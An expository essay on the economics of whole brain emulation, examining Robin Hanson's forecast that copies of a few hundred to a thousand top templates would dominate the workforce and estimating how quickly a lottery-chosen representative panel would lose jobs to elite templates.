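# Economic pressure toward a few dominant templates in an emulation economy

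## Emulations, clans and the forecast of a few dominant templates

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and combine the scan and these models into a program that behaves as that person would. If such programs could do paid work, a firm that needed ten thousand accountants could train one and copy it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that most workers in such an economy would be copies of very few people. His later estimates range from a few hundred to a thousand.

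The forecast matters for deciding whom to scan first. A government or an international body might choose a first group that is representative of humanity. Employers would then decide which of them to copy, and investors would decide which new people to scan. After enough of these decisions, the workforce might look nothing like the original group, even without a vote to change it.

### What an emulation is

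An emulation is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. (Hanson calls it an "em"; in the 1990s he wrote "upload".) *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report contrasts this with a program trained on a person's diary, which could write in the diarist's style but would most likely invent a childhood memory if asked about one missing from the diary. An emulation would recall the memory or say that it had none.

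Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulating a mind to porting software to a new machine. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding the program itself. Similarly, engineers who understood brain cells could port a mind without knowing how it is organized. But they could not redesign it beyond some limited tweaks, so an employer who wanted a better worker would mostly have to find a better person to scan.

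As of late 2026, emulation research has reached the fruit fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord to simulate 172,433 neurons in a simulated body. The simulated fly walked to 95% of the odor sources, but some known pathways failed because a wiring map omits things they need. A human emulation is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons and spikes, and that simulations approaching human scale relied on simplified biology.

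### Copies and clans

An operator copies an emulation by reading out its state and writing it to a second computer while the first keeps running. The two minds start with the same memories and skills, then become less alike as each has its own experiences.

A copy needs no childhood or schooling. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from when he was writing his book on the subject, Hanson gave the example of training one emulation as a good lawyer and then copying it to make a billion good lawyers. A template is the scanned person whose emulation is the source of copies. A clan is all the emulations descended from one human.

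A clan's headcount could swing widely within a day. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. For this reason, Hanson told io9, most emulated workers would be short-lived copies. Some might retire to a very slow and cheap existence instead of ending. Either way, the number of copies in a clan is a poor guide to how much of the economy depends on it.

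### The forecast and its numbers

Hanson's numbers for the forecast have changed over time, and so has his reasoning. In 1994 he wrote that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the labor niches. He was discussing whether latecomers would get a fair chance, and the forecast applied only if the first model of a brain cost far more to make than a further copy, or if hardware was so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast. The early uploads would then win largely because they could gain experience and a track record before anyone else arrived.

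In the opening summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts that competition will make most emulations copies of the thousand humans best suited to the jobs. In a later chapter, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members he compares to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Elsewhere in the book, he estimates that almost all wages will have fallen close to the cost of hardware by the time roughly 1,000 scanned people are competing for work. This second figure is the number of competitors it takes to push wages down, not the number of clans that end up with the work.

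On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson later spoke of the few hundred most productive humans, out of perhaps ten billion available to scan. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, puts the number at "a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand". If a group chosen to represent humanity were scanned first, its prospects would depend less on whether the number is 300 or 1,000 than on whether being first matters more than talent. The group would have an advantage if being first mattered more, but the market would pass over most of its members if talent did.

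In the book, Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of talented people at the peak of their careers, with later scans being of younger people who are better able to learn. In 1994 he had raised the possibility that many of the earliest uploads would be cryonics patients, people frozen at death in the hope of later revival, if it was easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. So the first people scanned need not be the most productive ones, even in Hanson's own scenario.

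### What the forecast assumes

The forecast is conditional. Hanson told io9 that he wanted a clear idea of what is likely "if we do nothing" before anyone decided where to push, and he called the result a "no-pushing scenario". In the book he usually assumes competitive markets with low regulation, for two reasons. The first is that a world with few rules is easier to analyze, which is not evidence about what governments would do. The second is a prediction that if most places are slow and cautious about emulations, the economy will develop in the few that are not, and those will soon dominate the rest.

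If the prediction is right, a single country that protected its representative group would mostly remove itself from the competition without preserving the group's place in the wider economy. Hanson made a similar argument in 1994. He expected voters to react strongly against "machine-people" and perhaps forbid copying, but he thought that without a world government or strong agreements between states, a ban would only delay the transition. He allows that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the predicted outcome, though this would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

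Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive while human minds are still better than other software at much of the world's work. Part of his evidence was an informal survey in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. The typical answer was five to ten percent of the way to human ability, which implied two to four centuries in all. AI has since moved much faster. The question about templates still applies, but more narrowly, because the scenario does not need emulations to be best at everything. Hanson argued on The Jim Rutt Show that it would play out within whatever jobs they did best, as long as those made up a substantial share of all jobs.

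A few features of the scenario matter for a representative group:

- **Wages.** Almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities for one emulation. A subsistence wage is one that just covers these costs and other necessities. Hanson stresses that emulations on such wages need not feel hunger or pain, since they can live in comfortable virtual surroundings.
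- **Growth.** The economy doubles about once a month, against roughly every 15 years now, mainly because factories can turn out workers as fast as they turn out machines.
- **Duration.** The era lasts a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. The typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so a month on the calendar is some 80 years of its experience.

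Twelve doublings in a year would multiply an economy by 4,096 within a single term of most human parliaments. If the number of jobs grows in step, there are more than four thousand jobs at the end of the year for every one at the start, and somebody has chosen a template for each new job. Whoever makes those choices largely decides what the workforce looks like, however carefully a public body picked the first group.

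### A panel of one thousand

Suppose that the first people scanned are 1,000 adults drawn from the whole world by stratified lottery. The organizers divide the world's adults into groups, or strata, by region, sex, age and perhaps a few other traits. They then draw names at random within each stratum, in proportion to its size, so that a stratum with 2% of the world's adults supplies 20 members. One of the 1,000 might be a rice farmer from Java and another a tax lawyer from São Paulo. This is the representative panel, a first set of templates chosen to mirror humanity and not for productivity. (Whether mirroring humanity is enough to make the choice legitimate depends on consent and procedure as well.)

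The panel is the same size as the elite in Hanson's book, but the two would hardly overlap. If the thousand best templates are among the world's roughly six billion adults, a lottery of 1,000 has about a one in 6,000 chance of picking even one of them.

At the start, each member of the panel might hold an equal share of jobs, wealth and votes. A clan's job share is its fraction of all emulated jobs, its wealth share is its fraction of all capital, and its vote share is its fraction of political say.

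A clan's share of jobs and its share of wealth can diverge quickly. Suppose the farmer's clan starts with a thousandth of all jobs and capital. For a year it keeps the same number of copies at work, while its capital grows as fast as everyone else's. If the number of jobs grows in proportion to the economy, the clan's share of jobs falls to about one in four million, but its share of wealth stays at one in a thousand.

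A group could grow richer and still lose its share of total wealth. In 1994 Hanson argued that ordinary people who never uploaded could become much richer by owning stakes in firms that lent to uploads, even as their wages fell. But he expected the descendants of those who did not join the highly copied few to make up a declining share of the population and hold a declining share of total wealth, as "a rich but marginalized lineage". The farmer's clan could also lose wealth share if others saved more or found better investments.

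A clan's share of the vote depends on the voting rule. If every emulation has one vote, a clan could gain influence by copying itself just before an election. Under a rule of one vote per template, the farmer's clan would keep its thousandth of the vote however few jobs it held. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation works badly and that weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Faster emulations need more hardware, so under that rule political influence would tend to rise with spending on computers.

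### Two sources of pressure

The panel's members would compete with one another even if nobody else were ever scanned. Among 1,000 people chosen by lottery, some will be much better than others at tax law, and employers who want tax lawyers will copy those people. Before long, most working tax lawyers might be copies of a few panel members. The workforce would then no longer resemble humanity, even though every worker descended from the panel.

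The panel would also compete with elite templates scanned later, from people chosen because they are among the most productive in the world at some job. The panel would have the advantage over them that Hanson described in 1994, because its members would have more experience and lower costs, and employers would already be familiar with them. Hanson thought this advantage would be larger if politics delayed the first uploads for longer, because cheaper hardware would let the first uploads copy themselves and run fast from the start.

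It is much less clear how long such a lead would last. In the book, Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience. Within a few subjective centuries, he expects, an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through three centuries in less than four months. A clan could restart from a younger stored copy, but that copy would lack the later experience that had put the clan ahead. The panel's member would then have little advantage over a newly scanned rival with more talent, except the clan's reputation and whatever capital it had saved.

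The two pressures also require different rules. A ban on new scans would keep the elite templates out, but the tax lawyer's clan could continue to displace the farmer's. A cap on the number of copies per clan would limit the lawyer's clan, but if scanning stayed open, employers could fill the remaining jobs with new scans of people from outside the panel.

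## How free copying lets the best worker take a whole job market

Hanson explained the mechanism in 1994 with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep whatever only one of them can have, such as her spouse, her job and a painting she owns, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

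If lawyers earn well above that minimum, nobody has to give the copy any money, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. Hanson then considers how the lawyer might feel about being copied. She may enjoy the company and dislike the competition for work. These feelings change the income she requires, but she will still agree to another copy as long as lawyers earn more than that.

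Each copy adds to the supply of legal work, which lowers the wage. The research group Epoch AI explains this effect in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* with a standard model in which output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is labor, K is capital and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If a is 0.6 and capital stays fixed, doubling the number of workers cuts the wage by about 24%. The lawyer's copies keep entering the market until the wage falls to the lowest she will accept. Lawyers who demand more lose their work, even though more lawyers are working than before. A large fraction of the lawyers still working are now her copies.

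Hanson measures these wages per unit of work, not per hour, so ability matters as well as willingness to accept low pay. A lawyer who needs $20 an hour and drafts four contracts an hour can charge $5 for each. Another who needs only $12 an hour but drafts two has to charge $6, so the first lawyer takes the market.

The same thing can happen in trades where no emulation has any training. If the wage would repay the cost of learning the trade, an emulation can borrow the money, learn it and then make copies of itself. Hanson expected this to go more slowly, since people learn most jobs largely by working alongside colleagues.

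### What sets the wage

Hanson gave io9 a rule for where the wage ends up once factories can make computers for emulations quickly:

**wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + competition premium**

An emulation's wage can't stay below its hardware cost (rent, power and cooling) for long unless someone subsidizes it. If the wage is much higher than that cost, it is profitable to build another computer and run another worker on it.

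Training costs a lot for some jobs, but a clan pays for it only once. Suppose that the hardware for one working career costs $100,000, and that training costs $500,000 for a tax lawyer and $5,000 for a janitor. If employers need only one of each, the lawyer has to bring in $600,000 over the career and the janitor $105,000. If they need a thousand copies of each, each lawyer has to bring in $100,500 and each janitor $100,005.

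The competition premium is the extra payoff needed for two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. If one clan has already trained a tax lawyer, a second clan has reason to hesitate, because once both are in the market, each may cut its price toward the cost of hardware and neither would then recover its training costs. The second clan will enter only if it expects the price to stay somewhat above the cost of hardware.

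In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that even under the most severe competition, the best clan can earn an extra amount equal to its productivity lead over the second-best clan.

It is unclear how far the total would exceed hardware cost. The factor of four in Hanson's book is only a rough limit. In 2016, a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and someone, apparently Hanson, guessed in an unsigned reply that 10% was typical.

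Pay would differ much less between workers than it does now. Able people earn more today partly because they are scarce. In a passage of his book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson points out that copying can make the most skilled emulations as plentiful as any other kind, so most of the premium for being smarter, healthier or better looking disappears. Employers who now hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors if both cost the same.

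Hanson expects individual wages to be more equal than today's, but the suppliers of labor to be more unequal. If every template costs about the same to run, an employer has no reason to choose a worse one, so jobs could be spread unevenly across templates even if pay were equal.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect weaker templates

The principle of comparative advantage, which economists often use to answer fears about stronger competitors, depends on a limited supply of better workers. When that supply is limited, a person who is worse at every task can still find work at whatever they are least bad at, because the better workers' time is worth more elsewhere.

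In this example, Ana is the tax lawyer from São Paulo and Budi is the rice farmer from Java. Both have learned to draft contracts and audit invoices, and each copy of either one costs $12 an hour in hardware. The example leaves out training costs and premiums.

| Template | Contracts per hour | Audits per hour | Hardware cost per contract | Hardware cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | $3 | $2 |
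| Budi | 1 | 4 | $12 | $3 |

Ana is better at both tasks, but Budi's disadvantage is smaller in audits. Suppose there are 100 copies of each, nobody can make more, and clients need 400 audits an hour and as many contracts as they can get. The best arrangement is for the Budis to do all the audits while the Anas draft 400 contracts. If about 67 Anas did the audits instead, the other 33 would draft about 133 contracts and the Budis 100, for a total of 233. Budi has a secure job because every hour Ana spends on audits means four fewer contracts.

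Now suppose that anyone can make more copies. A firm that needs 400 audits an hour can run 100 Budis for $1,200 or about 67 Anas for $800. It doesn't have to take Anas off other contracts, because it can make 67 more. Competition brings the price of an audit down to $2, at which a copy of Budi earns $8 an hour and costs $12 to run. Running him at half speed would not help, because his output would halve along with his hardware cost, which is roughly proportional to speed. Even if his clan owned the computer, it would earn more by renting it to a copy of Ana.

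Ana's time was scarce in the first case, but in the second only hardware is scarce, and running Budi on a computer means not running Ana on it. A template keeps getting work in a task only if its output per dollar of hardware is the highest for that task. If Budi could do seven audits an hour, each would cost about $1.71 and he would take the whole market for audits, however bad he was at contracts.

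Free copying limits how many templates can survive. Unless there are ties, each distinct task supports one template, and a versatile template may win several. If the economy had 300 distinct tasks, at least 700 members of a panel of 1,000 would have no work as emulations. The number of clans that remain therefore depends largely on how finely tasks divide. According to Reason, Hanson expects clans to specialize and work in mixed teams, so he is not predicting that one person will do everything.

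Training costs could protect a weaker template for a while, but only in a very small market. If Budi already knows how to audit and it would cost $500,000 to teach Ana, her saving of $1 per audit repays the cost after 500,000 audits. One Ana working 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to do that many, but 42 copies would need only about one year if there were enough audits to keep them busy.

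Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. As *AGI will not make labor worthless* explains, it determines which worker should do which task to maximize output, but not what anyone is paid. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the work that needs judgment because the computers are better used to read thousands of scans. This works for a biological radiologist, who does not need a computer to think, but an emulated radiologist would occupy a computer that could be running a better radiologist. Even the biological radiologist's pay would have a ceiling. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which Econlib cites, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills.

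### The economics of superstars

Economists had already asked why slightly more talented people sometimes get far more of the market. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) traces their explanation to a 1981 paper by Sherwin Rosen. Rosen assumed that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre concerts do not add up to one superb one. He also assumed that some technologies let one seller serve a very large market. For example, the best singer most people heard was a local one until the phonograph let them all listen to Enrico Caruso.

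Emulation greatly strengthens Rosen's assumption about reproduction because it copies the ability to do the work. A recording only repeats one performance, so it can replace a local singer but not a lawyer who has to read a client's contract and answer questions about it. Rosen's theory would apply to almost any job that emulations can do, including jobs that now depend on personal attention.

Rosen's assumption that less talented workers are poor substitutes for better ones matters less. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's model does not need it, because talented people produce more, and this alone makes total earnings rise steeply with talent. In the example of Ana and Budi, Ana still gets all the work even though clients do not care who audits an invoice.

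The theory carries over less well on costs, because an extra listener costs a recording artist almost nothing, while every extra copy of Ana needs a computer. Her advantage per audit has to come from doing more with the same hardware.

In later work, which Clement also describes, Michele Boldrin and David Levine showed that superstars can emerge under perfect competition, although Rosen's theory might suggest that they need some monopoly power. At first, cheaper reproduction raises wages at the same rate for everyone. Further drops in its cost crowd out the least efficient workers, until the superstar has the entire market. If an emulation economy followed the same path, every member of the panel might do well in the early months. A government that saw all 1,000 clans growing could easily conclude that the panel was safe, when copying was just not yet cheap enough to crowd any of them out.

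In Boldrin and Levine's model the superstar earns a disproportionately high wage, whereas a copy of Ana earns little more than the cost of her hardware. Both can be true if the clan collects the difference. Hanson estimates that the best clan leads the second-best by a little over 3% on a typical task. That lead is worth little for one worker, but a clan with a million workers earns it on each of them.

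### When many ordinary workers can replace one excellent one

Employers can often make up for lower ability by using more workers. Three copies of Budi do as many audits as two copies of Ana, because audits can be split into separate pieces. A novel or a difficult legal argument is harder to split. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that the best worker's lead over the median worker grows with the difficulty of the job, and becomes infinite once the median worker cannot do it at all.

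Even when the work divides easily, three copies of Budi need three computers to do what two copies of Ana do on two. A human who does two-thirds as much work as a rival can usually compete by accepting two-thirds of the wage. Budi cannot offer that discount, because his hardware costs as much as Ana's and the wage is already close to that cost. He therefore lacks the main way that less productive people keep their jobs today.

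### Consent, collusion and measurement

The mechanism requires some capable people to agree to be copied many times. Hanson allowed in 1994 that most uploads might not accept the lawyer's reasoning. But if Ana refuses, employers turn to the next-best lawyer who agrees, and the price rises only by the difference between the two. If 999 members of the panel refused to be copied beyond some modest number, the last one could still fill most of the jobs. Refusing lets a person stay out of the competition without protecting anyone else on the panel. (It also means that the market selects for willingness as well as ability.)

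The clans must also fail to agree on wages. Hanson's lawyer example requires enough willing uploads that they cannot effectively conspire. He expects the best few clans to coordinate somewhat, and in his blog post he measures the benefit in leisure. If the best clan competes fully with the second, its workers can take 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and the second clan's workers none. If the two coordinate, competition from the third clan still limits them to 30 and 10 extra minutes.

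Free copying, if anyone allows it, would further limit what collusion can achieve. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, imagined "open source" emulations who would do almost any job for whoever paid for their hardware. Other workers could then charge extra only for being better than the free ones, so collusion would probably raise wages a little without changing who gets the jobs. To protect Budi, the clans would also have to share out the work, and Ana's clan would lose the most by agreeing to that.

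Finally, employers need to know who is best. Adler (2005) reports in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts, although Rosen believed that stars are more talented. Emulations should be easier to compare than singers, because an employer can give copies of two templates the same task and see which does better, and a large clan has a long track record. This helps less when results take years to appear, as with a contract whose flaws only come out in a lawsuit.

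I doubt that poor measurement would help the panel much. If employers cannot tell two templates apart, they may all copy the one with the better reputation. They would then employ a million copies of the wrong lawyer, and the workforce would be just as concentrated.

### Can clan contracts hold wages up?

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that wages would fall all the way to the hardware cost. Whenever computing time becomes available, its owner will auction it to the highest bidder, and many copies would give up all their earnings to keep running. If a copy earns more than its hardware costs, another copy of the same person can offer to work for one cent less, and this undercutting continues until wages only cover the hardware.

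Hanson replied that the copies would not be free to offer to work for bare subsistence. A clan pays for its members' training and marketing, and in return they sign over a fraction of their wages. A member can make a copy to take a new job only if the copy will pay that fraction too, so the copy must earn more than subsistence. Clans without such contracts cannot cover their fixed costs and go bankrupt, leaving only clans that have them.

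The reader was not convinced and asked why anyone would honor a contract that required them to die when they could take a lower wage instead. A single defector would end the clan's margin, since employers could copy the defector without limit. If the clan owned its members and negotiated for them, it would have to stop them from escaping, and they would be clever and have every reason to try. Hanson answered that clans enforce these contracts, but did not explain how.

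I think Hanson is right that clans need enforceable contracts to recover the cost of training. If the price of legal work always fell straight to the hardware cost, nobody would pay to train a lawyer, and the price would rise until someone did. So the wage has to cover training on average, as in Hanson's formula. But I think the reader is also right that needing enforceable contracts does not show that clans can get them. Employers might refuse to hire escaped copies for fear of being sued, much as firms avoid pirated software, though Hanson warned in 1994 that illicit copying could be a big problem.

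Another commenter asked who would control the money if the contracts did hold. When a new technology arrives, a clan's cheapest plan might be to have one member learn it, switch off all the others, and replace them with copies of that member. Members who want to go on living would vote against this, so the most efficient clans might not give their members an equal say. Hanson thought clans were a best case for member control, because their members are so similar.

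Budi still wouldn't get his job back, because a defector who undercuts Ana's clan is also a copy of Ana, as is everyone copied from the defector. Ana's copies do the audits whether or not the contracts hold. If the contracts fail, though, the copies could have nearly all of the jobs in a market but almost no savings, while the profits go to employers, clients and the owners of the hardware.

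## How far and how fast a representative panel would fall behind

The figures for Ana and Budi were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. How far a real panel would fall behind depends on how much more productive the world's best workers are than the best of a thousand people picked by lottery. Hanson has published enough numbers for a rough estimate of that gap, and a simple growth model can convert it into months.

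### The best of ten billion people

Hanson's numbers come from the Overcoming Bias post in which he worked out how much leisure the best clan could afford. He treats people's ability at a task as independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out the curve is. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about one in 44 is more than two above it. The best of 10 billion people is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.147 above the second best. (The web guide *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the first figure at 6.45.)

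Hanson assumes that output follows a log-normal distribution, so each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies output by the same factor. In this model, the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, over 3% more productive than the second best, and 5% more productive than the third.

Hanson does not state how much each standard deviation raises output, but his figures imply it. The natural logarithm of 4.5, the middle of his range, is about 1.504. Dividing this by 6.4 gives 0.235 log points per standard deviation, or an increase of about 26%. At that rate, a lead of 0.147 standard deviations raises output by 3.5%, which agrees with Hanson's "over three percent".

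### The gap for a panel

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above the mean the best of n people will be on average:

**expected best = (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4**

The best member of a panel of 1,000 would be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the world's best person would be 3.16 standard deviations ahead of the panel's best. Multiplying that gap by 0.235 gives 0.743 log points, which is a ratio of about 2.1 (e^0.743).

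Suppose Ana is the panel's best tax lawyer, and the world's best tax lawyer now becomes an emulation too. Competition drives the price of a contract down until the newcomer earns just enough to pay for her hardware. The newcomer does 2.1 times as much work as Ana on the same hardware, so at that price Ana can pay for only 48% of hers. The newcomer can then take Ana's work, as Ana took all of Budi's.

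The table repeats the calculation for other panel sizes. The best-member figures agree with the formula to within about 0.01.

| Panel size | Best member (standard deviations above the mean) | Output of world's best ÷ output of panel's best | Share of hardware cost the panel's best can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.8 | 55% |
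| 100,000 | 4.39 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.4 | 70% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because they extend a bell curve out to one person in ten billion, where nobody has checked that it still fits.

Ana's shortfall is 52% of her hardware cost, about fifteen times the world's leading clan's slack of a little over 3%. The second-best clan could cover about 97% of its costs and might survive on small savings or a small subsidy, but Ana would need someone to pay about half her bills indefinitely. She could not close the gap by working longer hours, because Hanson's calculation already assumes the 70-hour week at which emulations are most productive.

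Luck also affects how good the best member of a panel of 1,000 is. Max Grossmann calculated that the highest of 1,000 normal draws falls between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above the mean 95% of the time. Over that range, with Hanson's figures, Ana would cover only 42% to 58% of her hardware cost.

Age limits would put the panel further behind. If only one person in ten is the right age for a job, the world has a billion candidates and the panel has 100. The world's best candidate is then about 6.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the panel's best. The ratio rises from 2.1 to 2.3.

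The table assumes that wages have fallen to the cost of hardware. If the world's best lawyer earned 10% more than her hardware cost, Ana would cover 52% of hers. Ana would break even if the best lawyer earned 2.1 times her hardware cost. Hanson's limit for wages, a factor of four, allows both cases. At the top of that range, Ana would comfortably cover her hardware cost, and even an average panel member could cover 89%.

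Wages could not stay that far above the cost of hardware for long, since further copying would push them back down toward it. Once they were close, even a modest productivity advantage would let a new lineage outbid the others for computers, as Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. So Ana's margin would last only as long as something kept investors from making more copies of her rival.

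### How the estimate compares with real workers

The weakest input is the spread of 0.235. Hanson cites Davide Provenzano's *On the world distribution of income* (2017) for the log-normal shape, but Provenzano studied the incomes of the world's population, not the output of people doing the same job. The 0.235 does not look like the spread of world incomes either, since it would mean that someone richer than 84% of humanity earns only 26% more than the median person. Hanson's post gives no derivation, so it is better to treat 0.235 as a guess and compare it with direct measurements.

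Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, review studies that measured the output of people doing the same job in the same setting. They model output as the product of a worker's ability, the worker's effort, and the surrounding technology and management. Income reflects all three. A rice farmer in Java may earn little because he has few machines, but as an emulation he would have the same tools as everyone else. Differences in world income therefore exaggerate differences in people's ability and effort.

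Within a single job, by contrast, wages can hide large differences in how useful people are. In hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where patients reach emergency staff more or less at random, the most expensive quarter of doctors spend at least $650,000 a year more than the cheapest quarter, which is much more than the differences in their salaries. Hoffman and Stanton find the same pattern in many of the jobs they review.

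The next table converts some of their measurements into log points per standard deviation, assuming log-normal output, and applies the results to a panel of 1,000.

| Work | Measured spread | Log points per standard deviation | Share of hardware cost the panel's best can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery cashiers | 90th percentile scans 21% more than 10th | 0.07 | 79% |
| Technology services | Standard deviation is 13% of average output | 0.13 | 66% |
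| Hanson's implied figure | | 0.235 | 48% |
| Call-center sales | 75th percentile sells 48% more than 25th | 0.29 | 40% |
| Scientific research | Standard deviation exceeds the mean in most fields | 0.83 or more | 7% or less |

Hanson's figure is well within the measured range, but the range is wide. The panel's best cashier comes close to breaking even, while its best researcher falls far short. The cashiers had no performance pay, and some could probably have scanned faster. The sales agents were paid partly by results and received calls at random, so differences between customers cannot explain the gap between agents.

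All of these people had also already been hired. Hoffman and Stanton think variation is almost certainly greater across the whole labor market than within a firm. A lottery would draw many people whom no call center would hire, so the spread in the panel is probably wider than the measured one.

Output tends to vary more between workers in complex jobs. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, report a 1990 meta-analysis in which the spread of output, relative to its mean, was about 1.5 times as large for attorneys and physicians as for people in medium-complexity jobs. If 0.235 is right for medium-complexity jobs, the figure for Ana's profession would be about 0.35, and she would cover only a third of her hardware cost.

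One reason may be that complicated work has many steps that all have to go right. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same research by a careers charity, calls this "o-ring production" after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has twenty steps. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of jobs without an error, more than twice the 36% for someone who gets each step right 95% of the time.

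Hanson thinks his estimate of the best clan's lead is too low, partly because most real distributions have fatter tails than the bell curve, meaning that extreme cases are more common. Daniel and Todd found a huge range here. The top 1% of people account for anything from about 4% to over 80% of the total in the fields where they found fat tails. (With Hanson's log-normal, the top 1% would produce only 1.8%.)

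For less complex jobs such as cook or mail carrier, Daniel and Todd report a normal distribution in which the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of output. This is hard to believe, because even the 3% figure requires a standard deviation of about three-quarters of the mean, which would give about one mail carrier in eleven negative output. They warn that they did not fully check their spreadsheets, and Hoffman and Stanton's measurements are a safer guide to ordinary jobs.

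The most extreme figures are the least relevant to the panel. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post suspected that those authors and their marketing teams are only slightly better than their competitors, in a winner-take-most market. An employer choosing between two emulated lawyers cares how many good contracts each can draft on one computer, which popularity does not increase.

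### Luck and prediction

A lottery produces a few enormous winners, but copying a winner would not produce more winning tickets. 80,000 Hours points out that the difference that matters in hiring is the predictable difference in future output, which is usually smaller than the difference in past output. If investors scan the most successful person in a field, they may be paying for luck that the copies won't have.

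At least some of the difference is predictable. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, predict later mathematical publications, and scientists' past citations predict their future ones. Another commenter on Daniel and Todd's post cited a Canadian program that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. But Hoffman and Stanton report that schools find it extremely hard to predict who will be a good teacher. The best predictor is previous teaching experience, which doesn't help schools choose among applicants who are new to teaching.

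Some of a star's output also comes from the firm. One study that Hoffman and Stanton review followed security analysts as they changed employers and found that the accuracy of their forecasts depended partly on where they worked, but teachers' results seem to carry over between school districts. Dependence on the firm is less of an obstacle for emulations than for people, since Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, though an investor who wants a team has to scan every member.

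If records predict ability poorly, the panel would have an advantage that Hanson's figures leave out, because employers can test its members directly, whereas investors have to choose among biological outsiders by their records. If the correlation between records and ability is 0.5, the person with the best record out of 10 billion would have an expected ability 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, no better than the panel's best member at 3.24.

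Investors could compensate for this by scanning more people. The 1,000 people with the best records would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and scanning and directly testing them all would find one about 5.5 above it. That person would be 1.7 times as productive as Ana. Imperfect prediction would therefore narrow the gap and make it more expensive to exploit, but Ana would still lose if investors could afford a thousand scans.

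### How quickly elite templates would spread

Let E be the number of jobs held by copies of elite templates, and P the number held by copies of panel members. The odds, E divided by P, describe how the workforce is split. If E and P each grow at a steady rate, the logarithm of the odds changes by the same amount every month:

**log odds at time t = initial log odds + growth-rate difference × t**

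Suppose elite templates start with one job in 1,000. The odds are 1 to 999, and their natural logarithm is about −6.9. Elite templates hold half of all jobs when the log odds reach zero, so the difference in growth rates has to add up to 6.9 over time.

In Hanson's scenario, the whole economy doubles every month. If jobs for elite templates do the same, they grow at a rate of ln 2, or 0.693 a month. If jobs for the panel grow 10% more slowly, the difference between the two rates is 0.069 a month, and elite templates take about 100 months to reach half of all jobs.

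| Panel's growth rate compared with the elite's | Months until the elite hold half of jobs | Elite share after 12 months | Elite share after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 100 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% slower | 40 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 50% slower | 20 | 6% | 80% |
| No growth | 10 | 80% | over 99.9% |

Hanson expects the era to last a year or two. If the panel grew 10% more slowly, it would still hold more than 99% of jobs when the era ended. The panel would have to grow about 42% more slowly for the elite to hold half of jobs within two years.

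The time elite templates take to reach half of all jobs grows only with the logarithm of the panel's head start. If elite templates started with one job in a million instead of one in a thousand, they would take only twice as long to reach half.

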